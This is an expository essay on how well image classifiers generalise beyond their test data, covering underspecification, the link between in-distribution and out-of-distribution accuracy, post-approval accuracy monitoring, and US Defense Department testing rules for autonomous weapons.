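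When data come from only a few sites, a common method is to train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every site has been left out once. With ten hospitals, this gives ten test results, whereas setting aside two hospitals for testing gives only two. The ten classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent, and none of them is exactly the classifier the team will eventually use.

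### Classifiers that tie on the test

Two classifiers can get the same score on a held-out test and behave very differently at a new site. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such classifiers. Engineers can't use the test to choose among them, and which one they get depends on chance.

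They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to exp((β − γ)t), where β is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the daily rate of recovery. Suppose the data show growth of 0.2 a day. Both β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 with γ = 0.3 fit perfectly. If nobody intervenes, the share of the population infected at the peak is

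1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = β/γ,

which is 30% for the first pair of values and 9% for the second. More data from the early days wouldn't help to choose between them, though knowing how long people stay infected would.

A neural network can fit the same data in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting parameters and the order of the images. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on the ordinary test but varied much more on some distorted photographs, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks that detect eye disease when they tested them on pictures from a type of camera that the training data did not include.

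The same thing could happen with tanks and trucks. If background and shape predicted the label equally well in the desert, one training run might produce a network that relied mostly on sand, and another a network that relied mostly on turrets. Both networks would pass tests in the desert, but only the one that relied on turrets would be much use in snow.

Engineers can respond by training several networks and comparing them on a stress test, which deliberately changes something such as the background or the camera. This takes little extra work if they were going to train several anyway. But the network that does best on snowy backgrounds is not necessarily better in fog, and its top score is partly luck. They need to test it on new snow images to measure how well it handles snow.

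### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

Held-out accuracy still often predicts which of two models will do better elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. On several kinds of natural shift, including satellite images from later years and camera-trap photographs from new places, models that did better on one test nearly always did better on the other. This held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

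The relationship is close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy out) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b depend on the shift. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 80% accuracy in-distribution gets 63% out-of-distribution, and one with 90% gets 78%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model remains better. Effective robustness, the measure on which CLIP did so well, is the distance above such a line.

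This finding is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, because a line can fit well across models ranging from 50% to 95% accuracy even if models with the same in-distribution accuracy differ by several points out-of-distribution. Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for eliminating weak models but is a poor way to choose among the best.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was much weaker for some artificial distortions, such as certain kinds of image noise, and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on some real data the models with the best in-distribution accuracy did worse on data from other distributions. They warn that choosing models by held-out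 accuracy alone can discard the most robust ones.

The pneumonia experiment with altered rates shows the same reversal. The network that scored highest at its training hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. The comparison is not quite the same, because the five networks had different training data and different combined tests. Still, the result suggests that the line is less trustworthy when a model could have raised its held-out score by learning something specific to the sites in the collection.

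### Approval and monitoring

A claim that a detector is 90% accurate is hard to use without knowing the test conditions. A useful approval would give the error rate for each sensor, altitude, viewing angle, terrain and season. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, proposes estimating a model's accuracy in advance for every combination of such conditions, and calls the set of estimates an accuracy surface. Averages can hide a lot of variation. In a speech recognition study that Piratla cites, the best systems got 4% of words wrong for American accents and between 11% and 55% wrong for Indian ones.

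The number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three light levels, three altitudes and two sensors make 72 combinations, and testing each on 50 labelled images would take 3,600 images. Piratla reduces the number of labelled images needed by using a statistical model to estimate the accuracy for rarely tested combinations from the results for similar ones. The estimates depend on a good list of conditions, and nobody at Mount Sinai would have listed "black and white reversed" before finding the emergency department's images.

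Conditions also change after approval, so someone has to keep checking. Besides using out-of-distribution detection, they can label a small random sample at regular intervals. Suppose a classifier was approved at 95% accuracy, and an analyst checks 50 of its outputs each week. The analyst expects two or three errors and could raise an alarm at seven or more. If accuracy is still 95%, there will be a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If accuracy has dropped to 80%, the analyst has about a 90% chance of raising the alarm in the first week.

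For a mine detector, the sample has to include images in which it reported nothing, or nobody would notice a fall in recall.

### Directive 3000.09

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. Striped paint on trucks would be one such countermeasure. The weapon must also complete its engagements within limits of time, place and environment that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

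These rules address brittleness fairly directly, but the directive sets no error rate and no minimum number of test sites. A programme could test a weapon at two desert ranges and call the conditions realistic. Whether that was enough would depend on where the weapon was going to be used, and the officials reviewing it would need to ask about that.

If an autonomous weapon's way of operating changes, for example through machine learning, it has to be tested again to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended. Overnight retraining, which Project Maven used in Ukraine, is therefore harder to apply to such a weapon, since every new version would need tests. Maven differs because it shows possible targets to people and does not fire at them.

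In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department, now called the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version or what it would change about testing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions affect testing because they determine which systems have to meet the directive's requirements.

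Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a separate order, a memo dated 28 September 2026, to speed up approval of weapons and sensors for stopping drones, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If one part of the government has already cleared a test result or a use, others must rely on that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

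Sharing test results saves time and makes sense for a device like a radio, which works much the same way in most places. It is riskier for a system that recognises drones with a camera, because the same drone can look very different against a desert sky and in falling snow. For such a system, a move to a new climate should count as a material change even if the hardware and software stay the same.
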